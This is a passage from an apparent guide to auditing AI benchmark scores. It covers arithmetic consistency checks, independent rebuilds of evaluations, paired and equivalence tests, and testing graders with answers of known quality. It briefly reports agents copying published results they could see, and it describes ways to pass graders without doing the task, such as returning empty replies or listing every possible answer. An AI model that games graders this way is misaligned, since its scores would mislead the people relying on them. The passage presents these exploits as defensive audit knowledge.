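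A failed check proves that the printed scores, the stated procedure and the assumed rounding cannot all be correct. Unlike a comparison between two runs, this conclusion has no sampling error. But the arithmetic doesn't identify which part is wrong, because a typing error, a dropped item, an unmentioned average and a fabricated result can all produce the same failure. The auditor should therefore state the conditions, as in "96.9% is impossible if all 400 requests were counted and each was scored 0 or 1 in a single run."

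Passing this test proves almost nothing, because someone inventing a result could pick any whole number up to 400, divide it by 400, and get a consistent percentage. It also doesn't confirm the denominator. If the hypothetical developer had published only "97.0%", that figure would have been possible for any number of requests from 394 to 400, so the developer could have left out up to six without the auditor noticing. Because the developer reported 388 of 400, the auditor can confirm that the division is right, but this settles only the first of the eight claims.

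The test also weakens quickly with more answers or fewer decimal places. The table shows what share of all percentages could occur if each answer scores 0 or 1 and ties may round either way.

| Answers counted | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | All | 20% | 2% |
| 400 | All | 60% | 4% |
| 990 (198 items, five runs) | All | 99% | 10% |
| 2,000 (400 items, five runs) | All | All | 20% |

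These shares are roughly the chance that a randomly wrong score would pass. On the 198-item test, the check has about an 80% chance of catching such an error in a single run's score reported to one decimal place. Averaging five runs removes nearly all of that chance, but reporting the average to two decimal places raises it to about 90%. Checking several scores on the same items also helps. If ten single-run scores on the 400-item test were all randomly wrong, the chance of all ten passing at one decimal place would be about 0.6%.

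The chance of catching an error depends on the case. Fazekas and Kovács simulated the misuse of artificial copies in the premature-birth data 1,000 times. They detected it in 71% of the simulations when scores had four decimal places, and less often when scores had fewer. In the skin-lesion data, a change of one in the last digit of accuracy was almost always detectable when scores had three decimal places.

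Scores from individual runs would make averaged results easier to check. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, averages three runs on 100 grammar items per language. Each run's score must be a whole percentage, but the average can be any multiple of a third of a point. The median gap between a model's best and worst runs in a language is 22 percentage points. Even publishing only the lowest and highest scores would help, because Fazekas and Kovács's test can include them as further conditions.

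A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no use of GRIM or mlscorecheck on language-model scores, so it is unknown how many errors they would catch in those scores. Many of the scores come from thousands of items or undisclosed averages, where the arithmetic rules out little. Publishing the number of correct answers for each task and run would let readers check the averages directly.

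## Rebuilding the evaluation from its specification

A rebuild directly tests whether anyone could run the evaluation from its specification, which an auditor can't tell from reading the document and checking the arithmetic. People or models who haven't seen the reference implementation write a second one from the specification. If the two programs behave differently, either the specification allows more than one reading or at least one of the programs doesn't conform to it.

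Matching behaviour is harder to interpret, because the builders may have followed either the document or habits they share with the original authors. A good rebuild procedure helps the auditor tell which they followed.

### The procedure

The auditor first freezes the specification by saving one version and giving it to every builder. The auditor also decides in advance which inputs to compare the programs on and when two results count as equal. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026), which concerns tests of cryptographic software, recommends declaring any new test cases beforehand rather than adding them after looking at the failures. Otherwise an auditor could choose cases that make two programs look alike.

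Next, the auditor keeps the builders away from the original code and the published scores. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents redo the analyses of social-science papers from the methods and the data. In early versions, the agents could see the published results and often copied them. In the final version, each agent received a description of the methods and results tables with every number blanked out. Kohler and colleagues then checked which files and web addresses the agents had opened, looked for results typed directly into the code, and reran any job with a leak.

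These records matter because finished code doesn't show where it came from. In the experiments in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), agents rewrote software with the original in their workspace. Neither of two measures of textual overlap detected this access, which was visible only in the prompts, logs and workspace contents.

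As they work, the builders log every choice the document did not settle. They use the nine settings in the checklist as headings, and an entry might read "The document does not mention empty replies, so I counted them as non-refusals." The log is needed even when the scores match, because a good builder often guesses right, which can hide an omission that a weaker builder's errors would expose. Kohler and colleagues found that stronger agents had fewer discrepancies traceable to gaps in the papers, although the gaps were the same for every agent.

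The auditor then tests the programs without querying the audited system. The auditor gives every program the same test items and compares the exact prompts they produce. The auditor also gives every grader the same prepared replies and compares the verdicts. For the invented refusal test, these replies would include an empty one, one cut off mid-sentence, and one that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions.

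When the specification determines the correct verdict, the auditor should take the expected result from the text. *Do Open-Source Video Ad Clients Follow VAST 4.3?* (2026) checks software against an advertising standard this way. The usual alternative is differential testing, which treats disagreement between programs as a sign of a bug, so it misses bugs they all share. An auditor without the reference implementation can still compare the rebuilds with the text and with one another.

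Shared inputs cover only what someone thought to test. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes seven versions of a software package for physiological recordings, each in a different programming language. All seven pass 1,098 standard test cases and 877 older ones against the original C programs, which the paper calls strong evidence for the tested inputs but not a proof of equivalence. Some behaviour may also go unobserved. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for the tokens that keep users logged in, has ten implementations that share one set of tests, which does not check timing, memory use or log output. In an AI evaluation, prepared replies would never trigger a time limit or a retry after a server error.

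The auditor runs the rebuild on the audited system only after this, and then compares the resulting score with the published one. A builder who sees the published score earlier can keep adjusting the program until it produces the same score, perhaps through two errors that cancel out. Finding the cause of any remaining gap between the scores is a separate task.

### People or models, and whether they may ask questions

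Researchers rebuilt published work by hand long before AI agents could. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code. An attempt generally succeeded if the new code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, with some allowance for differences in speed and ranking. Raff reproduced 162 papers (63.5%). Raff recalled that the failures came mostly from ambiguous notation and missing steps or settings, and rarely suspected that the results were false. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence that the original score is wrong.

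For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors with questions. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The answers may not explain the whole difference, since Raff suggests that a reply could also have increased the motivation to keep trying.

Once an author has answered a builder's question, a successful rebuild no longer shows that the specification was sufficient on its own. To test the specification and still get answers, an auditor can first ask the builders to finish one version from the specification alone. The builders then submit their questions in writing, all of them receive the same answers, and the auditor adds the answers to a new version of the specification.

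People can be slow to reproduce a result, and Raff's longest reproduction took four and a half years of intermittent work. Models are cheap enough to run that they can build the same evaluation many times, but they often fail. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 recent machine-learning papers, each with one result to reproduce and a computing budget.

| What the papers' authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
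|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Each row covers different papers, so missing code may not account for the whole decline. The 41% matters more to an auditor because even with everything they needed, the best agents failed on most papers. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the document. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and stronger models may do better. Before blaming a specification, an auditor should try the same builder on an evaluation that others have already rebuilt successfully.

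Kohler and colleagues got better results on a narrower task. They used 48 papers whose original code was known to reproduce the published results, and tested seven combinations of model and agent software. The best combination matched the sign of 91% of the coefficients that it produced, and more than 80% were within 1.96 of the original standard errors. (Calling every coefficient positive would have matched 68% of the signs.)

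The largest share of the discrepancies came from papers that described their analysis incompletely or wrongly. One paper did not specify which code in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. However, a language model assigned these causes, and human checkers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined.

Even an isolated model may have seen the original code in training. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* advises anyone who claims that an agent worked independently to state this limitation. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code, when asked to identify papers from anonymised code and data, gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them. That makes simple recall unlikely but does not rule out partial exposure,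 and a model is probably more familiar with the code of a famous AI benchmark than with the code of an economics paper.

One rebuild is rarely enough, because the auditor can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from a vague document or a builder's mistake. Even the same agent gets different results across runs. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the work on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the matched coefficients differed from one run to another by more than 1.96 original standard errors. If five builders split three to two over a setting, the document probably leaves it open. If one builder differs from the other four, the auditor should first look for a bug in that builder's code, though the other four may share a mistake.

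### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently of one another, as engineers once hoped. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

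Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the faults that programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

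Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

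Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or omission in the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Builders can therefore make the same mistake even when the specification is clear.

Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification, 23 models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected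 if the programs failed independently.

Using different programming languages hardly helped. Each language had 419 cases on which at least two of its programs failed. There were only 429 such cases overall, so at least 399 were common to all three languages.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the code only partly supports this. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. These programs got the geometry wrong even though the question was clear. An ambiguity about how to measure an angle caused a smaller group of failures.

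Majority voting still removed many errors. Across all 17,296 groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but fails when two of the three share a mistake. An auditor who takes the majority of several rebuilds as the correct reading of a specification could likewise accept a shared mistake, even if the builders come from different companies.

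### What a specification determines

Determinacy is the degree to which a specification forces all conforming implementations to behave alike. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, define it as a fraction:

det(*S*) = |Det(*S*)| / |Δ|

Here Δ is the set of all decisions that an implementer of specification *S* has to make, such as which data type to use for a date. Det(*S*) contains the decisions that are the same in all conforming implementations. If a specification leaves 20 of 100 decisions open, its determinacy is 0.8.

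Nobody can examine every possible implementation that conforms to a specification, so the obvious estimate is how often a few actual builders agree. Grynets and colleagues tested that estimate with a specification for moving a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL, which use different dialects. The same language models translated 75 pieces of database code twice, once with the full specification and once, as a control, without any specification. The researchers then tried to load each translation into PostgreSQL and measured how often the models had made the same decisions.

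| Measure | Models compared | No specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that loaded without errors | Two | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Code that loaded without errors | Three | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Agreement between models | Two | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Agreement between models | Three | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The specification made the code much more likely to load but had no measurable effect on agreement. Grynets and colleagues repeated identical runs three times on 25 of the 75 pieces to learn how much the results varied by chance. The difference in agreement between the two conditions had a median spread of 14.4 percentage points. They estimate a spread of roughly 8 points for all 75 pieces, still far more than the change of 0.7 points with three models or 3.5 with two. The 25-point gain in loading exceeded its spread of about 13 points.

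Without any specification, the models agreed about 83% of the time because they had learned the same industry conventions. Grynets and colleagues found no measurable gain in agreement on any decision that the specification fixed. The models chose the same error codes 100% of the time with or without the specification. Where it offered a choice of options, agreement fell from 89% to 52%.

This misled the researchers in an earlier run. The models agreed on 97% of error codes, and the researchers credited the specification. They later discovered that they had never given the models the part that covers error codes.

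Models can also agree more often while following a specification less closely. After one revision of the specification, the models disagreed less often because they more often ignored the same rule. The specification also did not make the results more correct. When the researchers compared the migrated data with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks matched both with the specification and in the control. An example attached to one rule led the models to write ten invalid declarations, while the control had none.

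The study covers one migration, with a specification written for a fictional organisation and only a few models. Its finding on agreement may not apply to AI evaluations, which contain more arbitrary choices. AthenaBench's scoring formula, for example, has an undocumented constant of 7.7. No builder would choose that number by habit, so including it in the specification could raise agreement a great deal. But builders may well set the temperature to zero regardless of the specification. An auditor needs a control to tell these cases apart.

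### A control for the rebuild

When language models rebuild an evaluation for an audit, some builders should therefore receive the task without the specification. Suppose the invented developer has now published answers to the seven open questions about its refusal test. The auditor gives ten builders the full specification and ten others only the 400 requests and the instruction to measure how often the model refuses. The results below are also invented.

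| What the document requires | Builders' choices with the document | Builders' choices without it | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of zero | All ten use zero | All ten use zero | The agreement may be habit |
| Empty replies do not count as refusals | All ten comply | Four do the same | The document probably made the difference |
| Replies of up to 4,000 tokens | All ten use 1,000 | All ten use 1,000 | The builders agree and none conforms |
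| Evasive replies count "where appropriate" | Five count them | Five count them | The wording settles nothing |

If the developer's own code also stopped replies at 1,000 tokens, all ten rebuilds would match it on that setting, and all eleven programs would violate the specification. Comparing scores would not reveal the error. The auditor would find it by checking the programs against the text of the specification, so the expected results on shared inputs should come from that text.

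The control group must use the same models as the group given the specification, or a difference between models could look like an effect of the specification. The auditor should also have each model build the evaluation more than once, to see how much its choices vary by chance.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Programs can match on every test even if the specification remains largely untested. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for recording whether the exact version of a claim has the evidence and approval it needs for publication. They paired each of two programs that produce such records with each of two that verify them. The test had 80 classes of cases with three instances each, and they froze the programs before using a public source of random numbers to set the values. All four combinations gave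 the expected result on all 183 scored instances.

Tiltack and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the programs conform independently. Before the freeze, they had used AI assistance to change all three builds involved, partly to make them match the reference program and known results. They had also withdrawn 17 of the 80 classes from scoring. Before those withdrawals were complete, qualification runs had shown 9 discrepancies in 192 scored instances. In the final test, the four combinations disagreed on 21 instances, all in withdrawn classes.

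Some of the matches were also less informative than they looked. In 36 of the 183 instances, one verifier's verdicts came from the adapter that connected it to the other programs, not from the verifier itself. Tiltack and colleagues also found a test case meant to check whether the programs would reject two events in the wrong order. The programs rejected it because of an accidental timing error in the test case instead. They concluded that output agreement alone was "insufficient evidence of fault coverage".

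An auditor can reduce this risk by recording the reason for each verdict and by testing pairs of prepared replies that differ in one feature. For the invented refusal test, one reply might apologise and then give the harmful instructions, while the other gives the same instructions without the apology. If the specification says apologies don't matter, both replies should count as non-refusals, and a grader that gives them different verdicts is reacting to the apology.

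## Explaining a difference between the original score and the rebuilt one

Suppose the rebuild of the invented refusal test yields 372 refusals in 400 requests (93.0%), while the developer reported 388 (97.0%). The four-point gap might come from the developer's code, the specification, the rebuild, or a model that has changed since the original run. It might also be chance, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The auditor checks for chance first, since another run might close the gap.

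### Whether chance could produce the gap

An auditor who has only the two totals can treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical size when only chance is at work, is then

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 400 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 400) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The observed gap is about 2.6 times as large (z ≈ 2.6), and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 1% of the time.

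The two runs used the same 400 requests, so their results are not independent. If the model refused a request in one run, it probably refused it in the other. If the developer releases the result for each request, the auditor can compare the two runs request by request.

| | Refused in the rebuild | Not refused in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in the original | 368 | 20 |
| Not refused in the original | 4 | 8 |

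Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for data of this kind. It ignores the 376 requests on which the runs agree. If both programs gave every request the same chance of a refusal, each of the other 24 would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a tossed coin. The test statistic is

z = (20 − 4) / √(20 + 4) ≈ 3.3

and 24 fair coins would split at least this unevenly about once in 650 tries. Chance is now a much poorer explanation than it was in the unpaired test.

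Some disagreement between runs is normal even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. Kübler and colleagues point out that a few such changes can alter a whole answer. The paired test allows for this noise because it measures whether the disagreements fall mostly in one direction, and harmless noise should fall about equally in both.

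Pairing also saves queries. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. In the invented example, the ratio is smaller, about 1.6.

When the developer withholds the item-level results, the totals still limit what the paired test could show. The original run had only 12 non-refusals, so the model can have refused at most 12 requests in the rebuild but not in the original. If it did refuse 12, it must have refused 28 in the original but not in the rebuild. Even then z would be 2.5, so the auditor can be fairly confident that this gap is real, though closer scores would leave the question open.

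Repeating the rebuild also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from generating new answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points. However, an auditor can usually repeat only the rebuild, so the noise in the developer's single original run remains.

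### Why finding no difference does not prove sameness

Now suppose the rebuild had counted 384 refusals, one percentage point below the original, with ten requests refused only in the original and six only in the rebuild. The paired test gives z = 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. That doesn't show that the two programs agree, since a test on few enough requests would miss almost any difference.

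To show agreement, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and presumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data reject this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. One has the null hypothesis that the rebuild's rate is lower than the original's by the margin or more, and the other that it is higher by the margin or more. Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. The three invented results below use a margin of 3 points.

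| Refusals, original and rebuild | Refused only in original / only in rebuild | z | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 and 372 of 400 | 20 / 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 to 6.0 | The scores differ |
| 388 and 384 of 400 | 10 / 6 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Equivalent within 3 points |
| 97 and 96 of 100 | 3 / 2 | 0.4 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Unresolved |

The last row has the smallest z, and so the least evidence of a difference, but its sample is too small to establish equivalence. Kotawala likewise warns that two models are not shown to be equal just because the gap between them is too small for a benchmark to detect.

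Singh gives a formula for the number of items an equivalence test needs. It assumes no true difference and an 80% chance of success:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

Here *d* is the share of items on which the runs disagree and *m* is the margin. With 6% disagreement, as in the first row, a margin of 3 points requires 413 items. A margin of 1 point requires nine times as many, about 3,700, so a 400-item test can't show close agreement unless the runs very rarely disagree.

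The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the rebuilt score and justify it by how people will use the result. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. The same margin is more lenient in a refusal test, where a fall from 97% to 94% doubles the number of harmful requests the model does not refuse, from 12 to 24. A regulator might well find that unacceptable.

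Two scores can be equal even when many of the individual results differ. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. The scores were equal in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 17.17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right. A rebuild can also match the original total while treating many requests differently, so an auditor should report the number of disagreements along with the difference in scores.

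### Re-scoring the stored outputs

Once chance seems unlikely to explain the difference, the auditor looks for the cause, starting with the scoring. Running the rebuilt grader on the developer's stored replies shows how much of the difference comes from the scoring rule, without sampling error.

Suppose this lowers the original count from 388 to 378 because ten of the replies were empty, and the developer's grader counts an empty reply as a refusal while the rebuilt grader does not. The difference in scoring then explains ten of the 16 missing refusals. If the same ten requests also got empty replies in the rebuild, they are among the 20 that only the original counted as refused. Without them, there are ten disagreements in one direction and four in the other, and z falls to 1.6. The 90% interval for the remaining gap of 1.5 points runs from just below 0 to just above 3, so the auditor can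 no longer detect a difference but can't quite establish equivalence.

Scoring choices can have far larger effects. Singh took one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and changed only the rule for finding the final answer in the text. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. In the audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of denominator had an even larger effect. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only two of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100.0% if the denominator includes only readable answers and 0.2% if it includes all questions.

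An auditor without the developer's outputs can re-score only the rebuild's outputs. In the invented example, counting the ten empty replies as refusals would raise the rebuild's total from 372 to 382, which suggests a cause of the difference but doesn't prove it. Trying more rules until the total reaches 388 would give even weaker evidence, because seven open settings with two options each allow 128 combinations, and one of them may well produce 388 even if the developer used different settings.

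### Changing one setting at a time

Re-scoring can't explain differences that arise before grading. For these, the auditor changes one prompt or inference setting in the rebuild, keeps the rest fixed and generates new replies to the same requests. New replies reintroduce random variation, so each change needs its own paired test. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 37%, so the auditor should confirm any apparent cause with a second run.

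A token limit produced one of the largest effects that Berriche and colleagues measured. The code for SecEval, a cybersecurity test, limits replies to five tokens, but the service through which they ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The program stored the error messages as answers, and the grader found enough stray letters from A to D in them to give a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%.

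Decoding had a large effect on one model in CyberMetric, where the paper specifies random sampling and the released script leaves the choice to the server. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the paper's settings. Its answers to 274 of the 500 questions changed in correctness, 237 from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of this to format, because under greedy decoding the model often continued the instructions and never gave an answer. The score changed by 3 points or less for eight of the ten models, and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

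Settings can also interact. Qwen3.6 gained 85.9 points on RedSage-Bench when the line-break stop was removed and the token limit was raised together, so the gain can't be attributed separately to either change. An auditor who had changed only one of these settings might have seen little improvement and wrongly ruled that setting out as a cause.

These examples are among the worst cases in the audit, but the combined effect of ordinary choices was also large. Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models under a common harness, a single program that standardises the nine settings where the benchmarks allow it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one of the eight benchmarks. That is an easy condition to meet, but shifts of this size occurred in 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark. Each of these shifts kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the simulations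 that redrew the questions at random. The simulations did not cover variation between repeated runs of the same model, and the common harness is only one of several reasonable sets of choices.

### Three versions of MMLU

A case from 2023 shows how a benchmark's name can hide such choices. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that ran the same questions.

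| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most likely one as its answer. Stanford's HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so a model got no credit if its most likely next word was none of the four letters. The Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text. The leaderboard used the Harness, which put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B. The original code put Falcon-40B 7.8 points behind LLaMA-65B, and HELM put it 6.6 points behind.

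The prompts differed too. The Harness left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:". Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring separately, so the table doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap came from each. The original code and HELM produce similar scores although their scoring rules differ, but their prompts are also nearly identical. The maintainers later changed the Harness to match the original code, which closed the gap but didn't show which difference had caused it.

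In a later comparison, Stanford researchers ran 25 models on MMLU with standardised prompts. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, report that 18 of the scores were within 2 points of those the developers had published, and the other seven were all 2.2 to 5.0 points lower. That pattern is unlikely to be chance, and it would fit developers choosing favourable prompts. But Mai and Liang also note that many developers had not published their prompts, some had tested internal versions of their models, and one provider's service rejected the standard prompt format.

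### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Recent models seem less sensitive to small differences in wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. The programs all used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature with the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That 6-point gap is within noise for 198 questions, because the standard error of the difference between two independent runs near 77% is about 4.2 points (z = 1.4). Repeating the same program produced a similar range of scores.

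This result shows that an auditor who rebuilt GPQA-Diamond and got 75% instead of 79% would have no grounds for suspecting an error. It doesn't show that the prompts are equivalent, because an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points would need 344 items even if two prompts disagreed on only 5% of the questions.

Epoch AI found that other factors had larger effects. Changing the agent's scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. For open models, the company serving the model mattered most. Some providers returned empty or shortened replies, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. The cybersecurity results are consistent with these effects, since GPT-5.4's score barely changed when the decoding changed but fell to almost nothing when a token limit blocked every reply.

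Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark whose rule-based grader recognises equivalent expressions, scores were stable without a judge model, which supports the argument that rigid rules are at fault.

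On multiple-choice questions, however, the comparison changes more than the scoring, because the usual method reads the probabilities of the options while the judge reads a written reply. Averages can also stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 GPQA questions under all 12 prompts, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict every time. In further counter-evidence, Berriche and colleagues separated the effect of new prompts and inference settings from the effect of replacing a fixed rule for reading answers with a judge model. The new prompts and settings reordered the models more on five of the eight benchmarks.

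Rigid matching is therefore a good explanation to test first when a small change of wording moves a score by tens of points, and the easiest test is to re-score the replies with a more flexible grader. If the gap remains, the auditor has to look at how the program generated the replies.

### Assigning the gap

A gap shows non-conformance when the specification fixes a setting, one of the programs (possibly the rebuild) does something else, and correcting that setting removes the gap or a measurable part of it. In the invented example, the developer's published answers exclude empty replies from the refusals, so a developer's grader that includes them violates the specification and adds ten refusals to the count. The 40-point effect in CyberMetric is also non-conformance, though the fault is in the released script and may not have affected the published scores.

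If both programs follow a permissible reading of the specification and still produce different scores, the specification is at fault. The developer's original one-sentence description didn't mention empty replies, so under that description, the difference caused by the same ten refusals would be attributed to the incomplete text. The difference between 100.0% and 0.2% on CTI-Bench also comes from an incomplete specification, since the documentation doesn't define the denominator. Likewise, SecEval's token limit appears in the code but not in the documentation, so a reader who had only the documentation could have chosen 16 tokens without breaking any rule.

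Some gaps can't be placed in either category because the evidence needed to classify them no longer exists. The developer may not have kept the original replies, or the provider may have replaced the model under the same name. A rebuild can then differ from the original even if the specification is complete and both programs follow it. In the invented example, the six leftover refusals could come from chance, an undocumented change to the model or a server setting. The auditor should report them as unexplained instead of adding them to the ten that have a known cause.

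## Testing the grader with answers of known quality

In a known-answer test, an auditor submits answers whose quality they already know and checks the grader's verdicts, which they can do without inspecting the grader itself. Comparing two graders instead would show where they disagree but not which one is right, and graders that agree may share a mistake.

The auditor needs a way to submit answers to the grader, which black-box access to the model does not provide. Some benchmarks have a public leaderboard that scores uploaded answers. Otherwise, the auditor can send the developer a file of prepared answers, shuffled and unlabelled, and ask for the grader's verdicts. If the developer refuses, the auditor can test only the rebuilt grader.

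### Right, wrong and empty answers

The auditor should record the correct verdict for each answer before the grader sees it. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering software, did this and had a second person check the labels. Its graders accepted all 96 reference solutions and all 85 alternative solutions, and rejected all 21 empty submissions. The reference solutions passed only after review and repair, so these results don't show how often the graders erred at first.

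The correct answers used to test the grader should include some that differ from the reference solution, because a grader built around that solution may reject every other correct answer. The reference can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that if the reference program also generated the answer key, the two will agree perfectly when tested against each other, and an error can remain indefinitely.

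Errors often cluster in one kind of answer. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a grader that accepted 3 of 800 wrong answers and rejected 6 of 400 right ones. All six described the correct surface but divided it into a different mesh. If a developer's model always produces such meshes, the grader could reject far more than the average 1.5% of its correct answers.

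Wrong answers are most useful when they are nearly right or exploit a likely weakness in the grader. For example, a grader that searches the reply for the correct phrase may accept a reply that lists every possible answer or puts "not" before the correct one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both cases in a checklist for benchmark designers.

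Empty answers are the easiest to prepare, and they can expose serious faults. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is that nothing changes, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the successor, τ²-bench, still has 23 tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks. Language-model graders can also misjudge empty answers, which accounted for all three of the grader's errors in the known-answer tests in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026).

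The auditor should also submit some answers twice, since *Veritas* found two tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose verdicts changed between repeats. But an unexpected verdict can result from the auditor's environment rather than the grader. On 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests in the environment used for *Veritas*, and the paper treats these as failures of its own setup.

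### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

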